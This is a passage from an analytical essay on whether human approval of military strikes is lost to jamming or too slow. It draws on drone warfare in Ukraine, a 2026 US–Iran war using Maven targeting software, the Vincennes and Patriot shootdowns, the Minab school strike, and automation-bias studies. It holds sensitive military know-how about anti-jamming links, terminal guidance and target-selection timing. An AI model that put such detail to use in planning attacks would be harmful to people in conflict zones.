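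The comparison also depends on the pilots' skill. Bondar's interviewees said that even highly skilled pilots usually succeed only 30 to 50 per cent of the time. If a unit already has such pilots, terminal guidance might raise its success rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, much less than the headline figures imply. The software also makes up for pilots' mistakes, hills that block the signal and delays of two to three seconds in the link, so part of the gain is unrelated to jamming. A "hit" means reaching a tank or trench, not necessarily destroying it.

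The guidance is cheap, however. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a module with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million that it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5 per cent, according to Breaking Defense (2025). That was a goal, so it doesn't show how many such drones reached the front.

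### Ways to keep a person connected

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable that carries commands and video as light. Radio jamming has no effect on the cable, so the pilot can see and steer until impact, even when the drone is behind a hill. Wire-guided torpedoes and anti-tank missiles have long worked in a similar way. Both armies in Ukraine have used fibre-optic drones widely since 2024.

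The cable's main limits are length and weight. Standard coated fibre weighs a little under 70 grams per kilometre, so 10 km adds about 0.7 kg and 20 km about 1.3 kg, not counting the spool. A small drone has to give up some explosive or battery to carry it. Spools of 10 to 20 km are common, and longer ones exist. The fibre can snag or break, and every attack uses up a spool, whose price matters when the weapon can cost as little as $400, according to The Cipher Brief.

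Relays shorten the distance the operator's signal has to cover. If a second drone repeats the signal from 2 km away, the jammer in the earlier example has an advantage of 4 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. A relay flying high can also pass signals over a hill. But a relay requires another aircraft, which the enemy can shoot down, and Bondar notes that relays aren't always available or reliable in battle.

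Russia has extended the idea to networks in which drones can relay data for one another, according to Donald Hill in *Україна вибудовує нову оборону від дронів* ("Ukraine is building a new defence against drones"). Russia had also begun to use steered Shaheds, which are long-range attack drones, against Ukrainian gun crews. Hill describes one crew that was firing at a Shahed when a second one struck them. Russia, whose drone industry is growing fast, is therefore still investing in keeping people connected to their weapons.

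Changing frequency forces a jammer to spread its power. If a radio hops among 100 channels in an order the enemy can't predict, a jammer that covers all of them has only a hundredth of its power for each, which cancels the 100-to-1 advantage. The American firm Skydio built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, so the drone kept to fixed frequencies and struggled against Russian jamming in 2022.

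In 2024 Shield AI, another American firm, sent Ukraine the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone with frequency hopping and more powerful links. Later that year the company flew it against seven jammers on a test range. Ukrainian forces then launched one about 40 km behind the front and flew it 95 km into contested territory, where it found an air defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. Bondar's account draws on conversations with the company, but it suggests that a capable aircraft can get information out over more than 100 km. However, a V-BAT is much larger and more expensive than an FPV drone. Frequency hopping also needs upkeep. Patt told The New York Times that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before someone has to reprogram or replace it.

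A directional antenna focuses the operator's transmission into a narrow beam. At 2.4 gigahertz, a common drone frequency, a dish about half a metre across concentrates the signal roughly a hundredfold. A person or a motor has to keep it pointed at the drone. The drone can also carry several antennas and combine their signals so that energy from the jammer's direction cancels out, as the Russian bombs do with satellite signals. This adds weight and cost, and enough jammers in different directions can still overwhelm it.

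Laser links use no radio and have an even narrower beam. But they need precise aim and an unbroken line of sight, and cloud, fog or smoke can block them. They suit satellites and large aircraft better than cheap drones flying just above the trees.

Another approach is to send much less data. In the mid-2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) to let groups of drones work together where jamming made remote piloting impossible. Its specifications required developers to assume a link of no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, Paul Scharre told Kelsey Atherton of the defence news site C4ISRNET. Scharre compared this to a 1990s modem and said it could in principle carry a snapshot of a military object perhaps every other second.

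Two seconds at that rate is 12.5 kilobytes, enough for a small compressed photograph. At the same transmitter power, a slower message also puts more energy into each bit, so cutting a video feed from 5 megabits per second to 50 kilobits per second regains another factor of 100. The operator's reply can be even shorter, perhaps a few hundred bits for a yes or no and a code that proves it is genuine. This difference in size suits the geometry described earlier, because the short reply has to reach a receiver near the jammer, while the larger picture goes to a receiver further away.

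Low-bandwidth approval has limits. The pictures are coarse, and a lorry moving at 60 km/h travels 33 metres between snapshots. The drone must transmit, which may reveal its position. If 40 drones shared the channel, each could send a picture only about every 80 seconds. Scharre was also describing what the specifications allowed, and did not show that operators could make good decisions this way in combat.

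Sometimes the operator can wait for the link to return. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, shows the pilot how badly jamming is affecting the signal. The pilot can then switch on a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area. The pilot can then look for a target and select it as usual.

### Do failed links mean that machines must choose?

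If an operator can select the target before the link fails, the weapon doesn't have to select it, even if the operator can't reach the weapon near the target. Those who consider autonomous targeting necessary argue that losing contact there leaves the weapon to select the target itself.

Terminal guidance on many drones in Ukraine works this way. With The Fourth Law's module, a pilot finds a lorry in the video feed and flips a switch. A red square appears around the lorry, one algorithm follows it, and another flies the drone into it. Bondar reports that drones can lock on from an average of about 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions. A portable jammer with a radius of 250 metres therefore takes effect only after the pilot has chosen the target. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds and the last 250 metres in 9 seconds. Jamming may prevent the pilot from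 aborting during those seconds.

Many supposedly autonomous drones may still rely on an operator to approve the target. In a 2025 collection from the Modern War Institute at West Point, Bendett and David Kirichenko consider Russian claims about drones that pick their own targets. They think these drones probably use image recognition and terminal guidance to reach targets after an operator has approved the strike. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* also lists terminal guidance and target locking among the specific tasks that machine learning can handle on a drone. In 2026, The Cipher Brief still described full autonomy as rare.

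However, terminal guidance does not always work. Russia also runs large jammers that cover much wider areas, and if the link fails before the target comes into view, the pilot has nothing to lock on to. The lock may also break when a vehicle drives behind trees. If the software then finds a similar vehicle and attacks it, that vehicle may be the one the operator chose or a different one.

Some drones can already search for and identify a target without contact with the operator, once the operator has guided them to the area, according to an expert cited in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The drone is then selecting the target, unless the operator has already chosen a particular one. The same expert expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term, because a drone that flies 200 km on its own could make an error on the way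 and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

The engineering step from terminal guidance to machine selection may be small. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that automatically detects targets and recognises objects including tanks, artillery, infantry and civilian cars. The company is also working on drones that could search a specified zone and attack what they find there without communications. An army that buys millions of modules for terminal guidance would own much of the hardware for machine selection, even if it never meant to use it that way.

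Ukraine's experience therefore supports part of the argument that autonomous targeting is necessary. Links do fail, often close to the target, and onboard software is a good way to deal with that. But when a pilot can see the target from outside the jammed area, the pilot can choose it and the software only has to finish the attack. The case for letting software choose targets is much stronger when the weapon has to find one after losing the link.

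### From Ukraine to the western Pacific

Such cases may be more common in a war over Taiwan. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and the American island of Guam is about 2,700 km from Taiwan. The fibre-optic cables used in Ukraine are too short to cross the strait. The curve of the Earth also limits the range of ordinary radio. A ship with a 20-metre mast loses its radio link to a drone flying 100 metres above the sea when the drone is about 60 km away. A relay aircraft at 10,000 metres could reach the same drone from about 450 km away, but enemy air defences could detect the aircraft from a similar distance. Satellites avoid the horizon problem, but the enemy can attack or jam them too.

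It is hard to say how much heavier the jamming would be. The Washington Post reports that American forces might not have Ukraine's difficulties, because they have a more advanced air force and strong electronic countermeasures. But a Ukrainian official quoted in the article believes Russia shares what it learns with China.

A long-range weapon doesn't have to choose its own target. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone has attacked Russian oil refineries more than 1,250 km away. Analysts and intelligence officers prepare a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. Routes for long-range drones of this kind often have more than 1,000 waypoints, and some of the drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored ones. People choose the refinery long before launch, so selecting it doesn't require a link to the drone. An operator still usually steers the Lyutyi's final approach, though Ukrainian officials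 won't explain how the drone stays in contact. The same method would work against an airfield, a port or a fuel depot in the Pacific.

Ships are harder to target because they move. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, Ukraine now uses drones with ranges of 30 to 200 km that home in on their targets semi-autonomously, mostly against supply convoys on land. If such a drone flew at 200 km/h towards a warship 200 km away, it would take an hour to arrive. By then, a ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within about 56 km of its starting point, an area of nearly 10,000 square kilometres. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h would arrive in about 13 minutes, and the ship could have moved only about 12 km. Faster weapons therefore have less area to search on their own, but they cost far more than drones.

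A low-bandwidth link would help here too. An aircraft or satellite that could still see the ship might send the ship's new position to the drone in a message of a few dozen bytes, and a person would still have chosen which ship to attack. If no message got through, the drone would have to search a busy sea and tell its target from other warships and merchant vessels. The commander would have to choose between trusting the drone to do that within limits set before launch, using a faster weapon, and holding back the attack.

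## Whether human approval is too slow for massed attacks

An operator with a working link to a weapon still needs time to approve an attack. When Frank Kendall said that a force with a human in the loop would lose, he meant that people are too slow. That could be true even without jamming.

The argument that human approval is too slow combines two claims. The first is that a single decision takes too long, so the missile lands before the operator decides. The second is that there are too many decisions for the available operators, even if they could easily make any one of them in time. Earlier warning helps with both problems, but extra operators help only with the second, because ten people can't judge one missile faster than one person can.

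### A salvo of 60 missiles

Take some invented numbers. Sixty missiles arrive within 90 seconds, and four operators need 10 seconds to judge each one:

decisions possible = operators × (time available ÷ time per decision) = 4 × (90 ÷ 10) = 36

The four operators judge only 36 of the 60 missiles. Seven operators could judge all 60, as could four who needed only 6 seconds per missile. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the operators start at once and never judge the same missile twice. If the interceptors need the last 20 seconds to reach their targets, four operators have time for only 28 decisions. If a missile first appears on radar 8 seconds before impact, no number of operators can judge it in time.

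The system's default when nobody answers determines whether it fires at the 24. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, contrast "management by consent", in which the system waits for a person to agree, with "management by exception", in which it acts unless a person objects. Under consent, the defences let 24 missiles through, while under exception they fire at all 60 objects, including 24 that no person has checked. Cowen and Williams prefer consent because it keeps the operator engaged, except when there is almost no time to respond, as may be the case against hypersonic weapons. They proposed experiments on the question but reported no reaction times.

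Approving the whole salvo at once removes the bottleneck. Suppose a supervisor sees the attack developing and takes 30 seconds to decide to engage everything that comes from a given direction above a given speed for the next two minutes. That is three times as long as an operator would have spent on one missile, but the software can still engage all 60.

But she now has to judge whether this is an attack at all, and whether an airliner or a returning friendly aircraft could fit her description. She also has to decide whether to trust the software with objects she hasn't examined. Because she no longer judges whether each dot on the screen is a missile, a mistake in her description affects everything that fits it. Misjudging one dot would cause only one wrong shot or let one missile through.

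If an operator approves firing at 60 missiles already on her screen, she has arguably selected a "specific target group" in the Pentagon's sense, so the defence remains semi-autonomous. If her approval also covers missiles the enemy hasn't launched yet, she has approved a class of targets, and the defence is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, the central question of command is where human judgment "sits in time".

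Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone is designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a massed drone attack could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. However, a Shahed flies at roughly 180 km/h, so an operator who detects one 15 km away has five minutes, which is plenty of time to approve an interception. Approving each interception is harder when Russia sends many drones at once, but operators could solve this by approving interceptions as a group.

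### Where the time goes

Approval is only one of the steps that take time, and its importance varies with the mission.

| | Missile defence | Mobile launcher | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Hours to months |
| Detection | Often the largest loss | Often a large loss | Usually complete before the operation |
| Communication | Small if sensor and weapon share a ship | Can be a large loss | Rarely matters |
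| Legal review | Mostly in advance, through rules of engagement | Minutes | Part of planning |
| Weapon flight | Seconds, but a large share of the total | Minutes, during which the launcher may leave | Up to hours, with little harm |
| Approval | Seconds, which may decide the outcome | Minutes, which sometimes decide it | Minutes, which rarely matter |

The curve of the Earth hides low-flying missiles until they are close, which leaves a ship's crew little time to approve a shot. A ship with its radar on a 20-metre mast can't detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves until it is about 28 km away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second then hits the ship about 90 seconds later, and one three times as fast hits in about 30 seconds. To stop the slower missile 10 km out with an interceptor that flies at 900 metres per second, the crew has a little under 50 seconds to track the missile,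 identify it and approve the shot.

A radar aircraft at 10,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from about 420 km away, more than 20 minutes before impact. A major power would try to shoot the aircraft down. Losing it would shorten the ship's warning by far more than the 10 seconds a human decision takes, and those 10 seconds would then matter a great deal.

A fixed target, such as a bridge or a headquarters, will still be there after legal review. Most of the delay comes from preparation. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the first head of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI in targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes his rough estimate that his people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Taken literally, this means that automating all the gathering would make the work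 about 33 times faster without reducing the time people spend on analysis.

Legal review does not necessarily add a separate approval either. Hvylya, citing The Economist, reports that American military lawyers advise on targets but cannot veto them. A former commander said that a lawyer tells him what the consequences of a strike would be, and the commander decides.

Mobile launchers fall between the other two cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a launcher stops for 40 minutes. Analysts need 10 minutes to spot it, the report takes 20 minutes to reach an aircrew, legal review and approval take 5, and the missile flies for 7. The missile arrives after 42 minutes, 2 minutes after the launcher has left. Without review and approval, it would arrive after 37 minutes, in time to hit. If the report instead reached the crew in seconds, the missile would arrive after about 22 minutes,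 even with legal review and a person approving the shot.

Savings of that size may be realistic. The head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds during the 2026 war with Iran, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. He was describing warnings about threats to American aircraft, not orders to attack, but slow communication holds up both. If either faster communication or removing approval would let the attack succeed in time, the argument for removing approval is much weaker, at least while the communication links work.

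### How much the software finds in Ukraine

The best-known figure on volume comes from Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that analyses video from drones and fixed cameras. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* that the platform was automatically detecting 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment each week. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops detect 12,000 targets weekly with help of AI* (2024) dates the announcement to 23 September 2024. The figure counts detections, not approved strikes, and two drones that film the same tank might produce two detections.

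Whether people can properly check 12,000 detections a week depends on how many reviewers share the work. The average rate is one detection every 50 seconds. At 10 seconds each, checking them all would take 33 hours a week, less than one full-time job. At five minutes each, it would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40-hour weeks, which is a small number for an army of Ukraine's size. However, detections probably come in bursts, and reviewers must also decide which targets justify using a scarce weapon.

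The volume has probably grown since. In August 2026 the ministry said that a detection system trained with Avengers Labs was processing more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finding 70 per cent of all targets in real time, according to Janes. A count of streams can't be compared directly with a count of detections. If the 70 per cent is right, the system still misses or is late to find nearly a third of targets, and faster approval can't help until those targets are found.

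### The tempo of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data on one map, marks possible targets and suggests weapons to use against them. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. The pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, according to a CSIS count reported by Al-Monitor (2026).

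It is unclear how much of this tempo came from AI. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If it was only slightly more than double, American forces were already striking hundreds of targets a day in 2003, which is hard to reconcile with the CSIS figure unless the two comparisons measure different things. Katrina Manson, author of a book about Project Maven, told Democracy Now! that the first day's total was "not exclusively down to AI". According to Kane and Chaudhry, her book says that the programme has sped targeting up further, to 5,000 targets in a day.

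The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, said AI tools cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". If humans did make those decisions, and their reviews were more than a formality, the war is evidence that a military can attack planned targets at this scale and tempo without giving up human approval.

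The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they spent on each. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the strike on a school in Minab say that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, a figure that doesn't include the time spent reviewing each target. *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian article based on Bloomberg's reporting of the investigation, reports that staff had a few days for checks that took weeks or months in earlier conflicts. The command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from 10 people to 1.

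Other staffing figures come from exercises or from people with an interest in Maven. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff, a hundredfold saving. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at an Army corps, claimed only a tenfold saving for planning an operation on the scale of the Iraq war, according to Hvylya. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the software, said that for Iran one person did in two weeks the sort of planning that took 50 people six months in the Iraq war, according to Fox News' *America is 'humiliating' adversaries with advanced military tech*. That would be about a 650-fold saving.

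A smaller staff could have very little time to review each target. If 20 people each worked 12 hours on a day's list of 1,000 targets, with one person reviewing each target, they would have about 14 minutes per target. With 5,000 targets, they would have less than 3 minutes. Nobody has shown that the staff for Iran was this small, and officers had prepared much of the first day's list before the war began.

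The pressure to finalise that list quickly also came largely from the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming first attack. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so waiting might have lost them the element of surprise. But a government attacking fixed targets can choose to start a few days later or hit fewer of them on the first day, while a ship's crew with missiles coming over the horizon cannot choose when to respond or how many to face.

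### When something else sets the pace

Faster approval speeds up a campaign only if approval is the slowest step. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, argues that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers nearly nine months into the war, but Cooper says American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. The outcome doesn't prove that speed was useless, since a slower campaign might have gone worse. Still, other things held the campaign back more clearly than approval did.

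Munitions were one limit on the pace of attack. American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and about 1,100 JASSMs (cruise missiles launched from aircraft), and replacing them could take nearly four years, according to Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets*. If each target took one missile, that many missiles would last about ten hours at the rate of 5,000 targets a day given in Manson's book. The Americans later relied more on GPS-guided bombs and shorter-range weapons, partly because they were attacking targets nearer the coast.

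Defenders can also run out of interceptors. By April the Americans had used more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors, at over $4 million each. Suppose the crew facing 60 missiles had 40 interceptors and fired two at each missile. It could engage only 20 missiles, fewer than the 36 that four operators have time to judge, so removing the operators would not save the ship.

The speed of other attacks depended on intelligence. Israel said it had killed more than 250 senior Iranian officials by late March. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Israel relied on an intelligence apparatus it had spent decades building, which included recruited insiders and access to street cameras. Approving strikes a minute faster would have made little difference to an operation that took years to prepare.

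By July, after two weeks of renewed strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, Cooper told the White House that the designated targets were "mostly exhausted" (Axios, cited in Güngör (2026), *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets*). But 20 per cent of the targets chosen for the original campaign had still not been destroyed, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Mail.ru's *Глава CENTCOM обозначил дальнейшие шаги по ударам по Ирану* ("CENTCOM chief outlines next steps on strikes against Iran"). Attacking them would have meant returning to large-scale war, which was the president's decision, and targeting software could not have sped up that decision.

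We can learn less from Iran about the first hours of a war between the United States and China. Both countries would start with full magazines and long lists of known targets, and many of the most valuable targets would be ships and launchers that could soon move. Human approval might well be the slowest step in some attacks during those hours, and a delay of minutes could let a launcher fire or a ship escape. Cheap drones could prolong that period by giving each side too many weapons for its people to approve each target individually.

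## What human operators catch and what they miss

Requiring a person to approve each attack takes time, and the delay is worthwhile only if approvers stop some of the bad attacks. The clearest evidence comes from cases in which operators still controlled their weapons, because a severed communications link can't explain what went wrong.

### What a person can add

A person may understand a situation that a sensor only records. In 2004 Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader on patrol in Kirkuk, Iraq, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding, according to Military Times. Software that looks for people firing weapons would have correctly detected the gunfire but wrongly classified the men as a threat. But Ellison was there in person, and an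 operator viewing a coarse drone image might not have seen the man's face.

People can also recognise surrender, and the law of war forbids attacking someone who is surrendering. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an American reconnaissance drone, and its operators understood that they were surrendering. People do less well against deception. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of its rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at the copies.

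People sometimes doubt a result because it makes no sense. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at an early-warning centre, judged a report of five incoming American nuclear missiles to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. People may also consider the political consequences of an order. In 1999 Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, the British commander of NATO's force in Kosovo, refused an order to block the runways at Pristina airport against Russian troops because he feared that doing so could start a war with Russia.

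A person can also answer for an attack afterwards. That matters to victims and courts, but it prevents errors only if people expect to be held responsible.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis system combined radar tracking with missile control. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the US military, could compare the system's recorded data with what the crew told one another.

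Aegis tracked an aircraft that was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But a crew member reported a code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew checked an airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

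Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, the crew interpreted other information to fit that belief. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged him. But others told Rogers that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. Aegis displayed altitude as a number on a small readout, so operators had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The ship's radio warnings brought no reply, and most of them went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive.

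The Vincennes fired two missiles at the aircraft about seven minutes after it took off, as it climbed through roughly 12,000 feet, killing all 290 people on board. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

Someone could have stopped the attack by reading the altitude twice and announcing it, and another ship could also have stopped it. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, had judged that the aircraft was not a threat. He later wrote that he had failed to press the cruiser to check the aircraft's identification.

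Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly point out that the machine tracked the airliner accurately and the crew misjudged it. But an automatic mode with the same tracking might have held fire or shot the airliner down sooner, depending on how cautious its rules were about an aircraft that was heading for the ship and did not answer.

### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, errors that began in the automated system led American Patriot air-defence batteries to shoot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three men aboard.

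On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's published summary of its inquiry, the criteria for this class were very broad, covering missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no answer, probably because the transponder had failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also had limited information about nearby aircraft.

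The crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused their training on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A working transponder, a call to another unit or narrower criteria might also have saved it.

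On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, perhaps because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. Officers ordered the launchers to be made ready but had not decided to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired on its own once the launchers were ready. The officers had the authority to decide whether to fire, but did not understand that readying the launchers would amount to that decision.

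In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, traced the problem partly to Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the batteries encountered few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board called for more operator involvement and control.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, put more weight on training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that the Army had turned skilled operators into monitors, a job people do badly, while giving them too little practice to recognise when the system was wrong. In his view, an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automatic. Testers had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft before the war, but the Army had not prepared its crews for this.

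### The school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon began investigating in March. In mid-October its report was still secret, and aides to the defence secretary planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Accounts of what happened inside the American command therefore rely largely on anonymous officials.

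The evidence about the school is much firmer. It stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the school from the compound went up between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported a preliminary military finding that the United States carried out the strike, possibly because of outdated targeting data. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the initial investigation pointed to American forces.

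The military had better information than its target list contained. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which cites The New York Times, targeting staff relied on satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This account is hard to reconcile with the image from 2018, unless the staff's imagery was somewhat older or they missed what it showed.

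A United Nations fact-finding mission interviewed 73 people for its report on Iran and examined satellite images, photographs and videos. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to update the database and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission does not try cases, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court's.

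The mission also concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", as quoted in Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. This means the missiles hit the building people had aimed them at, so neither faulty guidance nor a stray missile explains the deaths. It doesn't show that the attackers knew the building was a school, and the mission based its finding about their state of mind on recklessness. Truthout nevertheless takes the phrase to mean that the United States intended to strike a civilian target.

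### What part did AI play at Minab?

The staff used Maven, Palantir's targeting software, and it recommended the school as one of the targets for the first day, but the accounts differ on the rest of what happened.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told reporters that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Free Press Journal and The Straits Times repeat the claim of over-reliance, but both credit the same Bloomberg investigation, so they add no independent confirmation.

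Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This differs from Bloomberg's account, in which people trusted software that gave no warning. Both accounts could be true if they concern different staff or different programs, but they call for different remedies, because better alerts would help only in the situation Bloomberg describes.

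In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources held people responsible. It added that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite photographs with new ones.

The claim that an AI model chose the school is speculation. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. A model may therefore have moved the school up the list, but no published evidence shows what any model did with this site. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target. A published log of how the site moved through Maven would do much to answer their question.

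People have made such errors without AI. In May 1999 American bombers destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target and raised his concerns with colleagues, but the mission went ahead.

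Ordinary checks such as a fresh satellite image, an internet search or a link between the analyst's notes and the database could have stopped the Minab strike. A review by civilian-harm specialists might also have helped, though officials don't know whether it would have raised questions about the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Planners left the specialists out, after cuts that reduced several of the Pentagon's teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as evidence that the military failed to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires whether or not software is involved.

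### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Case histories can't show how common it is, because investigators study disasters and rarely the times when an operator was right to trust the machine. Experiments can compare people who get a machine's advice with people who don't.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a security task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent they said the source of the advice was.

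People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice. However, the researchers did not assign levels of knowledge at random, so some other difference between the groups may explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public working at a screen, and they did not face the danger of a missile attack.

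Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task in which they had to watch a set of gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

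Professionals make these errors too. Mosier and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and found that they missed about 55 per cent of the automation failures they could have detected from their instruments. In medicine, a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. The difference between these figures is a reason not to apply either directly to a military command post.

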